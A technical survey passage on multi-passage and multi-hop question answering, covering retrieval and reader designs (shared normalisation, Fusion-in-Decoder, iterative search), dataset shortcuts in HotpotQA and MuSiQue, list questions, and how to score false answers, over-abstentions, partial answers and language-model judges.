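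In *What's in Your Head?*, Geva, Katz and colleagues (2021) measured how often a reader returns one of the numbers needed to calculate the answer. Crowdworkers marked these numbers for 400 DROP questions with computed answers. A BERT reader trained only on questions with span answers returned about one span per question. On average, 32% of these spans were numbers from the calculation, and most of the spans were wrong in some other way.

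### What abstention does to these questions

The question about Namibia can't be answered from either passage alone, because one doesn't name the successor and the other may not mention that Nujoma was the first president. A reader that judges both passages correctly will therefore abstain twice, and the user will get no answer instead of a wrong one. When the answer is a list, a reader that requires the whole list from one passage will likewise give no answer instead of a partial one. Learning to abstain can't produce the full answer in either case.

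Reader models trained on Natural Questions learn to abstain when the facts needed for an answer are in different paragraphs, because the dataset labels such questions unanswerable. Asai and Choi found one that asks how many states in India have at least one international border. In their small sample of these questions, a strong reader model abstained on about four in five, although a person might have found the answer by reading the same page carefully.

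### Putting all passages on one scale

A system that reads passages separately at least needs to choose the right one. Raw scores from different passages are not comparable, because ordinary training lets all the scores in a passage rise or fall together. The most effective remedy that Clark and Gardner tried was *shared normalisation*. The reader still processes each passage separately, but during training one softmax covers all the passages. If s(i, q) is the start score of token i in passage q, the probability that token a in passage p starts the answer is

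P(a, p) = e^s(a, p) / Σ e^s(i, q)

where the sum runs over every token of every passage sampled for the question. The end scores work the same way.

Suppose the correct passage has start scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0, with the 3 on the correct token, and a misleading passage has scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0. With separate softmaxes, the correct token has a probability of 0.87 regardless of the scores in the misleading passage. With a shared softmax, it has a probability of 0.60. If all four scores in the misleading passage then rise by 5, the correct token's probability under the shared softmax falls to 0.01, and the loss on the start token rises from 0.51 to 4.36. Training with a shared softmax therefore pushes the misleading scores down.

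Clark and Gardner trained a reader on pairs of paragraphs from the same article, at least one of which contained the answer. On whole SQuAD articles, it reached its best F1, 72.4, when it processed 15 paragraphs, and it was the only version that did not get worse as more were added. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because about 10% of SQuAD questions, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?", make sense only beside their own paragraph. On the web version of TriviaQA, the reader scored 71.3, compared with 56.7 for the best earlier system. When given only the correct SQuAD paragraph, it scored 80.2, slightly below the 80.8 achieved with ordinary training.

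Shared normalisation makes the system better at choosing a passage, but the answer still comes from one passage, so the system can't follow a chain of facts across passages or add numbers. Because the scores are comparable across passages, a developer could return every span above a threshold, which would be a crude way to answer a collection question.

### Reading passages together

Another approach lets information pass between passages before the reader chooses a span. The simplest way is to join the passages into one long input, so that the vector for "Pohamba" can depend on the sentence that identifies the first president, but the joined text soon exceeds the encoder's input limit. *FiE* (Kedia, Zaidi and Lee, 2022) instead extends the encoder so that tokens in separately entered passages can exchange information, and scores all the spans in one probability space. Its reader beat the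 previous best exact-match score on Natural Questions by 2.5 points, with a quarter of the parameters and about a third of the running time. However, most answers in Natural Questions are in a single passage, so this gain is weak evidence that the reader can follow a chain of facts across passages.

A model that reads several passages together can in principle answer a question that requires chaining facts across them, or a comparison whose answer is a name in the text. If it returns only a single span, it still can't list the Nets' players or add populations to get "72,024". A tagger that labels every token could return players from several passages, but it couldn't add the populations either.

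A model that writes its answer has no such limit. Fusion-in-Decoder, introduced in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020), encodes each passage separately with the question. A decoder, the part of the network that writes text token by token, then draws on all the encoded passages at once. The larger version reached exact-match scores of 51.4 on Natural Questions and 67.6 on TriviaQA. The same design can write a list, a total or "yes", but its answer is no longer guaranteed to be copied from the source. Kedia and colleagues also object that generative readers tend to be larger and slower and often invent content.

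A system can generate an answer and still show which text supports it. Geva and colleagues trained a model with two outputs, a tagger that extracts spans and a decoder that computes numbers. On questions that needed a calculation, the tagger found 56% of the numbers involved, and all of them in 41% of questions, although it was never trained to find them. Without the decoder, it found only 20%.

The tagger's choices were also connected to the calculation. The researchers took the digit that the tagger rated most likely to start a span and swapped it with another digit inside the model. This changed the computed answer in 41% of cases, while swapping two digits that the tagger rated irrelevant almost never did. Showing the extracted numbers beside a total would therefore help some users check the total, but in most cases at least one number would be missing.

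### Searching again when the reader abstains

These methods all depend on the search finding the necessary passages. For chains, the search often misses some of them, as Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed with *HotpotQA*, a dataset of 112,779 questions. For most questions, crowdworkers saw the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, one linking to the other, and wrote a question meant to require both. The rest compare two things of the same kind, such as two bands.

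The dataset has two settings. One gives the reader the two correct paragraphs mixed with eight similar ones, and the other makes the system search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues tested a reader based on Clark and Gardner's design and also tried giving it only the correct paragraphs. These are its F1 scores on the development set:

| Text given to the reader | F1 |
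|---|---|
| The two correct paragraphs | 63.6 |
| The two correct paragraphs and eight others | 58.3 |
| Ten paragraphs found by searching | 34.4 |

Adding the eight extra paragraphs lowered F1 by 5 points, and having to search lowered it by another 24. Nearly all of the second loss was on chains, where F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4. On comparisons it fell only from 55.1 to 50.7, because a comparison usually names both of the things it compares. A chain leaves out one of the names. For example, a question asking which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for doesn't include the name Buddy Hield, which the search engine needs to look up.

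Qi, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Open-Domain Questions of Varying Reasoning Steps from Text*, solved this by searching repeatedly and treating abstention as a reason to continue. Their system works in a loop:

1. It picks words from the question, and from any passages it has kept, to use as a search query.
2. The reader tries to answer from the question, the kept passages and one new passage, and repeats this for each new passage.
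3. If any attempt produces an answer with a high enough *answerability score*, the system returns the answer with the highest score.
4. Otherwise it keeps the most promising new passage and searches again, up to a fixed number of passages.

One HotpotQA question asks how many copies were sold of the book whose character gave the toad *Ingerophrynus gollum* its name. One system first kept a passage about the toad's genus, which was not one of the two passages it needed. It then found the passage about the species, which mentions *The Lord of the Rings*, added that title to its query, and found the answer, "150 million copies".

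The answerability score compares the proposed answer with "no answer". The reader has a classifier that scores four possible outcomes: a span, "yes", "no" and no answer. Let c(span) and c(none) be its scores for a span and for no answer. Let s and g be the ordinary start and end scores, with token 0 as the classification token, which stands for an empty span. For a span from token i to token j,

answerability = c(span) − c(none) + (s(i) − s(0)) / 2 + (g(j) − g(0)) / 2

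The last two terms are half of BERT's usual margin between a span and "no answer", and the first two add the classifier's margin. Suppose that after one passage c(span) is 1 and c(none) is 3, the best span's start and end scores are 4 and 3, and token 0's are 5 and 4. The answerability is −3, and the system searches again. Qi and colleagues found that this difference depends less on the length of the text than a probability does, so the system can use the same threshold after one passage or four.

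They compared this rule with always stopping after a fixed number of steps. The SQuAD questions here require a search of Wikipedia, and the scores are F1:

| When the system stops | SQuAD | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| When the answerability score is high enough | 60.9 | 78.4 |
| Always after one step | 61.7 | 19.0 |
| Always after two steps | 48.6 | 77.8 |
| Always after three steps | 41.7 | 78.2 |
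| Always after five steps | 25.9 | 72.8 |

No fixed number of steps works for both datasets, and a developer can't reliably tell from a question how many it needs. "In which U.S. state was Facebook founded?" looks simple, but no single English Wikipedia article gives the answer in its main text.

Questions that need more passages remain difficult. Qi and colleagues also wrote 530 questions that need at least three Wikipedia pages. They had trained their system only on questions that need one or two, and it scored 39.6 F1 on the new questions, compared with 69.9 on HotpotQA questions with the same version of Wikipedia.

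A system that searches repeatedly can also stop too early and answer "Sam Nujoma". *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes a system that checks for this error. It splits the question into steps and finds evidence for each. It then rejects a final answer that is only an intermediate name, already appears in the question, exceeds 15 words or has the wrong type. A type check alone would accept "Sam Nujoma", because the correct answer is also a person.

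The repairs therefore suit different questions. The table shows what each can do in principle, given what it is able to output:

| | Chain | Collection | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared normalisation | No | One item, or several with a threshold | No |
| Joint reading, one span | Yes, if the search finds every passage | One item | Only if the answer is in the text |
| Repeated search with an answerability score | Yes | One item, since it stops at an answer | "Yes", "no" or an answer in the text |
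| Generation from many passages | Yes, if the search finds every passage | Yes | Yes |

### Shortcuts through HotpotQA

A high score on HotpotQA does not prove that a system can reason across several passages. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a BERT reader that read each of the ten paragraphs separately and returned the answer from the one with the lowest no-answer score. It could not combine paragraphs, yet it reached 67.1 F1, less than 3 points below the best system on the leaderboard at the time.

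One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve protects. A reader is meant to find that the reserve protects bonobos and then look up the bonobo's former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can skip the first step and take "pygmy chimpanzee" from that paragraph.

People can take the same route. On 200 chain questions, they scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when the researchers removed one of the two correct ones. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 chain questions by what a person would need to answer them:

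| What the question requires | Share |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the others contain no competing answer | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| One paragraph, because it contains all the facts | 8% |
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4% |

Comparison questions were a better test of combining passages. The single-paragraph reader did little better than chance on those that clearly required both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first.

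Making the extra paragraphs more misleading does not ensure that a reader must combine passages to answer the chained questions. When Min and colleagues replaced the eight extra paragraphs with ones chosen to mislead their own reader, its score fell to 46.8. After retraining on paragraphs chosen the same way, it recovered to 60.1, still without combining passages, presumably because it had learned to recognise the new distractors.

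In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) looked for evidence that more capable systems use the shortcut, since its existence alone doesn't show that they do. They split each of 1,000 multi-hop HotpotQA questions into two simpler ones, checked these by hand, and gave them to three leading systems. The systems got at least one of the simpler questions wrong for 49.8% to 60.4% of the original questions they had answered correctly.

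For example, one system correctly answered "1999" when asked what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. When asked which film this was, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably found the year by matching the band's name.

The headline figures overstate the problem, partly because they count answers with slightly different boundaries as wrong. Under a more lenient rule, the range falls to about 38% to 49%. The figures also include cases in which a system answered the whole chain correctly but failed on its final step, even though the simpler question supplied the missing name. Sensitivity to wording can explain that failure, but skipping a step can't. The clearest sign of a shortcut is a correct final step with a wrong earlier one, which by exact match occurred in 30% to 34% of correctly answered chains, still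 a large share.

### MuSiQue and its unanswerable twins

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, set out to build chains that a system can't shorten. In their model, a system answers each step correctly with probability p, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r. Following a chain of k steps succeeds with a probability of at most p^k, while skipping to the last step succeeds with probability r. With p = 0.9 and k = 3, following the chain works at most 73% of the time, so if r is 0.8, the system scores better by skipping the first two steps. A good test needs r to be well below p^k.

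MuSiQue took simple questions from five existing datasets and joined two whenever the answer to one was a name mentioned in the other. To check that the second question depended on the first, it deleted that name from the second question and gave the question to a trained reader with the correct paragraph and nine others. If the reader could still find the answer reliably, the name was unnecessary and the pair was discarded. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test. First questions that a model could answer without any passage were also dropped. Crowdworkers turned the remaining combinations into 24,814 natural questions of two to four steps, each with 20 paragraphs.

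With the filters, a model limited to one paragraph scored about 30 F1 points lower than on earlier datasets of this kind. The best system Trivedi and colleagues tested reached 49.8 F1, against 78.0 for people.

Each question also has an unanswerable version, for which the researchers chose one step at random and made sure that its answer appeared in none of the 20 paragraphs. For example, finding the currency used where Billy Giles died requires going from Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. If no paragraph mentions Belfast, the first step has no answer, but the paragraph about the currency can remain. A model that skips the earlier steps and picks the only plausible currency will return "pound sterling" for both versions.

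A system earns its F1 on the original only if it correctly judges whether the original and its twin each have enough information. Otherwise, it earns nothing for the pair. If the two judgements are independent and each is correct 80% of the time, the system would earn credit on only 64% of pairs. The twins vary in difficulty because removing the last step also removes the final answer. One of the researchers judged 50 examples from their paragraphs and agreed with the label on 45.

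The twins matter more now than in 2021. The filters removed questions that the models of the time could answer from memory, but a current language model may well know, without reading anything, who succeeded Namibia's first president. Such a model would do well on the original questions and fail on the twins. Researchers often leave the twins out. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests models on the 2,417 answerable development questions, and *ConRAG* (2026) describes the same set. Scores on those questions don't measure whether a system would notice a missing link.

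### Lists spread over many documents

Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) created *QAMPARI* to test questions whose answers are lists. Its 2,000 development and test questions each have at least five answers in Wikipedia, and 13 on average. Programs generated the questions from a database and from Wikipedia's tables, and crowdworkers checked the answers and reworded the questions.

The researchers compared two kinds of reader that write their answers. One read 200 passages separately, giving a single answer or abstaining on each, and the system returned all the answers together. The other, a Fusion-in-Decoder model, wrote the whole list at once but could fit only 50 passages in memory. They paired each reader with a keyword search and with a neural search, which compares vectors instead of words.

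| Reader | Search | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, 200 passages | Keyword | 43.1 | 30.7 | 31.0 |
| Separate, 200 passages | Neural | 36.2 | 41.1 | 32.8 |
| Joint, 50 passages | Keyword | 25.1 | 36.8 | 28.3 |
| Joint, 50 passages | Neural | 7.8 | 39.1 | 12.5 |

For collections, then, it is reasonable to read passages separately if the system keeps every answer instead of only the best. Abstention helps because the reader can skip passages that add nothing, but it has to be very accurate. If 190 of the 200 passages contain no answer and the reader gives a false answer to 5% of them, the list gains nine or ten wrong items, almost as many as the average number of right ones. The reader also misses items when one passage contains several, since it gives only one answer per passage.

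Complete lists were rare. Even the version with the highest recall, which was also trained on Natural Questions, found at least 80% of the answers for only 31.2% of questions. Precision was probably higher than measured, because the reference lists are incomplete. One of the researchers spent up to 12 minutes per question looking for more answers to 200 questions, and found at least one for 70% of them.

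The keyword search accounts for much of the missing recall. Its top 200 passages mentioned 61.0% of the answers, and the separate reader returned 43.1%, so the search lost about 39 points of recall and the reader lost 18. With the joint reader, the search lost about 53 points, because its top 50 passages mentioned 46.6% of the answers, and the reader lost 22. The split is approximate, because a passage can mention a player but not who drafted them.

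The joint reader found just 47.5% of the answers even when Amouyal and colleagues gave it only passages that contained the evidence, so perfect search would not have been enough. They also tried text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, which could fit 15 passages in its input and found 20.0%. Current language models accept far longer inputs, which largely removes that limit, but a longer input doesn't help if the search missed the document.

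### Finding out which part failed

A developer can separate the two kinds of failure by running the same questions twice, once with the passages the search returns and once with the necessary passages added. Min and colleagues did this with their single-paragraph reader, which scored 67.1 F1 on HotpotQA's standard ten paragraphs and 39.1 with 500 paragraphs from a search. Adding the two correct paragraphs to the 500 raised the score to 53.1. Half of the 28-point drop therefore came from paragraphs missing from the search results, and the other half from the difficulty of choosing among so many paragraphs.

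For a chain or a combination, the developer should count a search as successful only if it returns every necessary passage. If a search finds each passage 80% of the time, independently, it finds both passages for 64% of two-step questions and all three for 51% of three-step questions. Reporting only that the search found 80% of the relevant passages would not show these lower rates. For a collection, the share of items found is more informative, because a list missing one player may still be useful.

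Some apparent failures are correct answers to vague questions. Qi and colleagues found that "What team was the AFC champion?", a SQuAD question about one particular Super Bowl, has a different valid answer for each season. They estimate that about 26% of the SQuAD questions in their training data, and 9% of those from HotpotQA, have acceptable answers in Wikipedia that the reference answers do not include. A developer should read a sample of the errors before deciding whether to improve the search or the reader model.

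## Scoring false answers and partial answers separately

A single F1 score combines how often a system answers when it should abstain, how often it abstains when it should answer, and how closely its spans match the references. Systems with the same score can therefore make different errors. A developer can distinguish the first two errors by scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately, but partial answers need their own measures.

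### Splitting the score

Since SQuAD 2.0 gives 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and 0 for answering it, the average over these questions is

unanswerable F1 = 1 − false-answer rate

On answerable questions, abstaining scores 0. If f is the mean F1 of the spans that the system returns for these questions, then

answerable F1 = (1 − over-abstention rate) × f

If a share u of all the test questions is unanswerable, the overall score is

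overall F1 = u × (1 − false-answer rate) + (1 − u) × (1 − over-abstention rate) × f

A program that always abstains has a false-answer rate of 0 and an over-abstention rate of 1, so its overall F1 equals u, the share of questions that are unanswerable. On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, this gives it a score of 48.9. Separate scores make the behavior obvious, because the program gets 100 on the unanswerable questions and 0 on the answerable ones.

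The official SQuAD 2.0 evaluation already reports separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, though many papers publish only the total. Even the F1 on answerable questions combines how often a system answers with how accurate its answers are. A score of 72 could come from a system that answers 90% of the questions with a mean F1 of 80 on those it answers, or from one that answers 80% with a mean F1 of 90.

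Two of the language models that Sinha and McDonald tested on radiology reports had almost the same overall score. The values in the last two rows below follow from the formulas.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LLaMA 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Overall F1 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| False answers | 18 of 154 (11.7%) | 35 of 154 (22.7%) |
| Over-abstentions | 59 of 460 (12.8%) | 28 of 460 (6.1%) |
| Answerable F1 | about 66 | about 69 |
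| Mean F1 of returned spans | about 76 | about 73 |

Maverick gave 17 more false answers, and Sonnet 4.5 withheld 31 more answers that the reports contained. These differences nearly cancel in the overall score, but only because about a quarter of the questions were unanswerable. At the same error rates, Sonnet 4.5 would lead 77.2 to 73.1 if half the questions were unanswerable, and Maverick would lead 69.7 to 68.4 if one in ten were.

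### Thirteen models on radiology reports

The study dates from October 2026 and covers 104 hospital reports. With no examples in the prompt, 11 of the 13 models had an overall F1 between 66.9 and 73.8, while their false-answer rates ranged from 11.7% to 26.0%.

With only 154 unanswerable questions, some of that range is due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.2% to 18.2%. Maverick, LLaMA 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.2 had reliably higher rates than Sonnet 4.5.

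Models with a higher overall F1 tended to give fewer false answers, with a correlation of −0.59. Part of that correlation arises because overall F1 includes credit for correct abstentions. When Sinha and McDonald used F1 on the answerable questions alone, the correlation shrank to −0.28, which can't be distinguished from zero with only 13 models. They also found no sign that a model gave fewer false answers on the reports from which it extracted the best spans, but a typical report had only about four answerable questions, too few to rule out a modest link.

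False answers made up 4.4% of all responses and over-abstentions 8.7%. Each scores 0 instead of 1, so together they account for 13.1 of the 30.8 points the average model lost. The other 17.7 points were lost on spans that did not fully match the references. RadQA-DPO, a much smaller model fine-tuned on this dataset, has a published F1 of 77.5 and exact match of 55.2. The best language model reached 74.8 and 48.2 under slightly more lenient scoring.

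### Splitting a change in F1

The same study splits any change in F1, for instance after a developer edits the prompt, into two parts. The *extraction* part covers answerable questions that the model answers both before and after the change. The *answerability* part covers all the others. For each part, the developer adds up the changes in score and divides by the total number of questions. An invented test with four questions shows the calculation:

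| Question | Score before | Score after | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered both times | 0.6 | 0.8 | Extraction |
| Answerable, answered both times | 1 | 1 | Extraction |
| Answerable, newly declined | 0.9 | 0 | Answerability |
| Unanswerable, newly declined | 0 | 1 | Answerability |

F1 rises from 62.5 to 70.0. Better extraction contributes 0.2/4, or 5 points, and the changed decisions contribute 0.1/4, or 2.5 points.

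Sinha and McDonald used this method to study the effect of worked examples in the prompt. They added an answerable question about a report's Findings section, then one about its Impression section (the radiologist's summary), and finally an unanswerable question. The unanswerable question asked about gallbladder stones, but the report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient who no longer had a gallbladder.

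| Examples in the prompt | Mean F1, all models | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate | Scout's F1 | Scout's false-answer rate | Scout's over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 17.5% | 11.7% | 67.2 | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| Findings | 69.8 | 18.3% | 10.8% | 66.0 | 40.3% | 5.4% |
| Findings and Impression | 70.6 | 17.1% | 10.5% | 68.2 | 34.4% | 4.8% |
| Both, and the unanswerable question | 69.3 | 14.3% | 14.2% | 66.2 | 12.3% | 18.5% |

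Across these prompts, Scout's F1 stayed within about 2 points while its false-answer rate varied more than threefold. A developer who compared the prompts by F1 would have seen little reason to prefer one to another.

Across all the models, the unanswerable example lowered F1 by 1.26 points. Answerability accounted for −1.27 points and extraction for +0.01, so the example changed how readily the models answered but hardly affected the spans they extracted. The models withdrew 272 answers to answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, they dropped 73 false answers and added 18 new ones, a net reduction of 55.

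The figure of 272 leaves out questions that the models newly answered. The over-abstention rates imply a net increase of about 220 over-abstentions, or four lost answers for each of the 55 false answers avoided. Scout accounts for 34 of those 55. The other 12 models together gave 21 fewer false answers and about 160 more over-abstentions.

Of the 272 answers that the models withdrew, 76% had an F1 of at least 50, so the trade-off is worse than if they had withdrawn mostly bad answers. The withdrawn answers had a mean F1 of 70.1, against 74.5 for the answers that the models kept, a difference that could be due to chance. Raising a threshold at random would give much the same result.

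The effect may not be specific to unanswerable examples. The researchers used one fixed set of examples, so a third example of any kind might have produced part of the effect. All the reports came from one institution, and no radiologist checked which false answers would mislead a clinician.

For the two answerable examples, the share of the improvement that came from extraction depended on how the researchers scored the spans. Token F1 rose by 1.4 points, and about a third of that gain came from extraction. RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical findings named in two spans instead of their words, rose by 2.4 points, with about three quarters of the gain coming from extraction.

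### Checking a model against other models

Sinha and McDonald also tried to improve the decision to answer without changing the spans. Their *consensus gate* keeps a model's answer only if a minimum number of the other 12 models also answered the question. Otherwise the system abstains. They chose the minimum that gave the best F1 on half of the reports, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

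With no examples in the prompt, the gate lowered the mean false-answer rate by 4.0 points and raised over-abstention by 1.0 point, with no detectable change in F1. That is about six fewer false answers and five more over-abstentions per model. Adding the unanswerable example led to about four fewer false answers and 17 more over-abstentions per model, though from a different starting prompt. The gate helped DeepSeek V3.2 most, lowering its false-answer rate by 14.4 points. When the prompt already included the unanswerable example, the gate lowered the mean false-answer rate by only 1.1 points.

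The gate needs 13 model calls per question. Checking against a single other model needs fewer and typically lowered the false-answer rate by 4.9 points, but it also lowered F1 by 1.3 points. A developer would also need a separate labelled set to choose the number of votes, since the study chose it within the test data.

### What token F1 misses in a partial answer

F1 can give the same score to an answer that omits unimportant words and one that omits words essential to the meaning. If a contract requires notice of "at least 12 months" and the system returns "12 months", precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4, so F1 is 0.67. "Monsoon trough" also scored 0.67 against "movement of the monsoon trough", though few users would miss the omitted words. If the reference is "not covered" and the system returns "covered", F1 is still 0.67, even though the answer reverses the meaning.

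*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets F1 to 0 if the numbers in the prediction and the reference do not match, whatever other words they share. Predicting "18 months" when the reference is "12 months" then scores 0 instead of 0.5. The rule does not catch a prediction that shortens "at least 12 months" to "12 months", because the numbers still match.

### Scoring lists

Lists add a second problem because the score depends on how the developer stores the reference answer. A shortened version of the pasta example from Gangi Reddy and colleagues has three correct items: acini di pepe, pastina and orzo. Suppose the system returns only "orzo".

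If the reference is one string, "acini di pepe, pastina, orzo", the answer "orzo" matches one of its five words, so recall is 1/5 and F1 is 0.33. If the reference is a set of three items, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. If the developer stores the items as alternative references, the SQuAD script takes the best match and gives "orzo" a perfect 1, because it accepts any one of the alternatives and has no way to require all of them.

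DROP's metric treats the answer as a set but gives partial credit within each item. It pairs each predicted span with at most one reference span, based on the words they share, then averages the pairs' F1 scores, counting unpaired spans as 0. "Orzo" matches one of the three reference spans, so it earns (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.33. The scoring function in AllenNLP, a software library that includes DROP's evaluator, accepts either a string or a list of strings, so a developer who joins the spans into one string gets ordinary word overlap without any warning.

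Li and colleagues use two metrics for MultiSpanQA. For the exact metric, which credits only perfectly matching spans, they compute precision, recall and F1 from totals over the whole test set. The partial metric gives credit for shared text. Let L(p, r) be the length of the longest unbroken string that prediction p and reference r have in common. Then

precision = average over predictions of the highest L(p, r) / length of p

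recall = average over references of the highest L(p, r) / length of r

The table applies these rules to three predictions, with length measured in characters:

| Scoring rule | "orzo" | "acini di pepe" | The whole list as one span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1, one joined reference | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Token F1, alternative references | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| DROP F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| MultiSpanQA, exact | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
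| MultiSpanQA, partial | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

When the reference joins the answers into one string, "acini di pepe" scores more than twice as high as "orzo" because it has three words instead of one. On the partial metric, "acini di pepe" scores 0.60 instead of 0.50 only because "acini" and "pastina" share the letters "in". The span that contains the whole list scores anywhere from 0 to 1.

The metric can change how far apart two systems seem. On MultiSpanQA, the tagger's 42-point lead over an ordinary reader that returned all its high-scoring spans shrinks to 8 points on the partial metric (75.2 against 67.6). The score of the reader that Li and colleagues trained to return one span around the whole list rises from 0.6 to 40.0.

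Scores totalled over a whole test set also give long lists more weight. If a system finds all ten items for one question and neither of the two items for another, its recall is 10/12, or 83%, although it failed on half the questions. In the expanded version of MultiSpanQA, "no answer" counts as one more span to get right, so the total again mixes false answers with missing items. A developer can avoid both problems by scoring unanswerable questions separately and reporting the share of lists that the system returned in full.

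Some annotated spans are only parts of one answer. Zhang and colleagues describe an annotation that marks "scheduled bus service" as two spans, "scheduled" and "bus service", because other words separate them in the passage. A system that returns only "scheduled" gets an exact-metric F1 of 0.67 for an answer that means nothing on its own.

### Asking whether an answer is good enough

Researchers have tried to judge answers by meaning instead of word overlap. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) treat a system's answer as equivalent to the reference if, given the question and the passage, it keeps all the relevant information and adds no misleading or excessive extra information.

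A longer answer that adds useful detail can replace a short reference, but a short answer that omits that detail can't replace a long reference. Token F1 gives the same score whichever of the two is the reference.

Raters first decided whether the answer was completely different from the reference, then whether it conveyed at least the same information. If it did not, they recorded whether the answer left out important information and whether it added misleading or superfluous information. The last two questions separate answers that are too short from answers that are too long, so a developer can reuse them to label partial answers.

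The researchers collected 23,260 ratings of SQuAD answers that did not exactly match a reference. Raters accepted 55% of the answers, and two raters of the same answer agreed 92% of the time. They rejected "June" when the reference was "every June", although its F1 was about 0.67. "Rain" has the same F1 when the reference is "infrequent rain", and it is plainly wrong as a description of Southern California's weather. But "secondary school" was acceptable for "secondary school teachers" because the question asked which teachers were retiring.

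Bulian and colleagues then trained a BERT model called BEM to predict these ratings from the question and the two answers. Its predictions matched the raters' judgments on 89.7% of test examples. Token F1 matched them on 76.0% when the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as equivalent, and on 82.9% with a tuned cut-off. BEM also depended less on having several reference answers. Scoring BiDAF against one reference instead of all of them lowered its F1 by 7.5 points and its BEM score by 4.2.

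BEM learned from extracted answers only, and its authors warn that it tends to accept extra details that a generative model may have invented. A 2026 test found it far too lenient on a different kind of answer. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared graders with people's factual judgements of 384 answers, most of them from chatbots. An ideal grader would have 0 in both columns:

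| Grader | Mean score given to wrong answers | Mean score withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Token F1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| BEM | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Language model, right or wrong | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Exact match looks worse here than it would on extracted spans, because chatbots often answer in sentences. The last row shows the researchers' own grader, which accepts answers that match the reference and otherwise checks Wikipedia.

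Bad scoring can also make a system abstain too much. In an earlier part of the same study, Feng, Zhang and Chen fitted rules that turn a model's stated confidence into a probability of being right, using exact match to grade the answers. Exact match marked 48 of 115 correct answers in the held-out data as wrong, and the fitted rules gave many good answers too little confidence. At a threshold of 0.8, the rules accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than the raw confidence did and rejected only 7.8 more wrong ones. On fresh questions, the overall harm was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

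### Language models as judges

Many developers now ask a language model whether a system's answer is correct, giving it the question and the reference answer. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested this on 1,288 answers from eight models. The verdicts of the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, had an average correlation of 0.85 with human verdicts, compared with 0.40 for token F1 and 0.22 for exact match.

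On questions about people's jobs, the correlation was only 0.35. The judge accepted "hip hop artist" when the reference was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", and a list of five occupations when the reference was just "actor". The human annotators rejected both. This group contained only 72 answers, to nine questions, but these are the errors to expect when an answer is a list.

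Other tests also found that judges have trouble with partial answers. In *AuthTrace* (2026), judges scored answers from 0 to 3, and most of their disagreement with people was over whether an incomplete answer deserved 1 or 2. *HotelQuEST* (2026) also reports that most disagreements involved borderline or partly correct answers. When Feng, Zhang and Chen ran several judges twice on the same answers, verdicts such as "partial" were among the least repeatable. A judge can therefore have a high overall agreement rate and still be unreliable on partial answers.

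Stronger judges and clearer instructions probably help. *SciEGQA* (2025) used a majority vote of five models, each told to reject answers that omit required information, and the vote agreed with people on 184 of 200 answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers and ranked four models in the same order as they did. But its rate of complete answers was 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points higher than the annotators' for all four. That bias is small enough for ranking systems, but it would matter to someone who needs an exact rate.

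A judge may also ignore the reference when it contradicts what the judge learned in training, as could happen with an old contract, an invented test document or a report that has since been corrected. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade against them. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. The paper calls this a fundamental limitation, but GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same test and never dropped more than 2.8 points in the main comparisons.

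For extraction, the judge has to check whether the *passage* supports the answer. A judge that checks facts against its memory or the web will accept a true answer that the passage does not contain, even though that answer counts as false when the question is unanswerable. Developers can score unanswerable questions without a judge, since any answer to a question correctly labelled unanswerable is wrong.

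To test whether the judge catches partial answers, a developer can delete part of each reference answer, such as "at least" or one list item, and count how many of the shortened answers the judge accepts. A person should still check a sample of the system's real answers.

### What to report

These figures describe a system at one threshold, so the developer should state that threshold with them. A risk-coverage curve can show results at other thresholds. When calculating confidence intervals, the developer should group questions about the same document, as Sinha and McDonald did, because one confusing document can cause several errors.

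| Measure | Questions included | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| False-answer rate, by type of unanswerable question | Unanswerable | Unsupported answers |
| Over-abstention rate | Answerable | Answers withheld |
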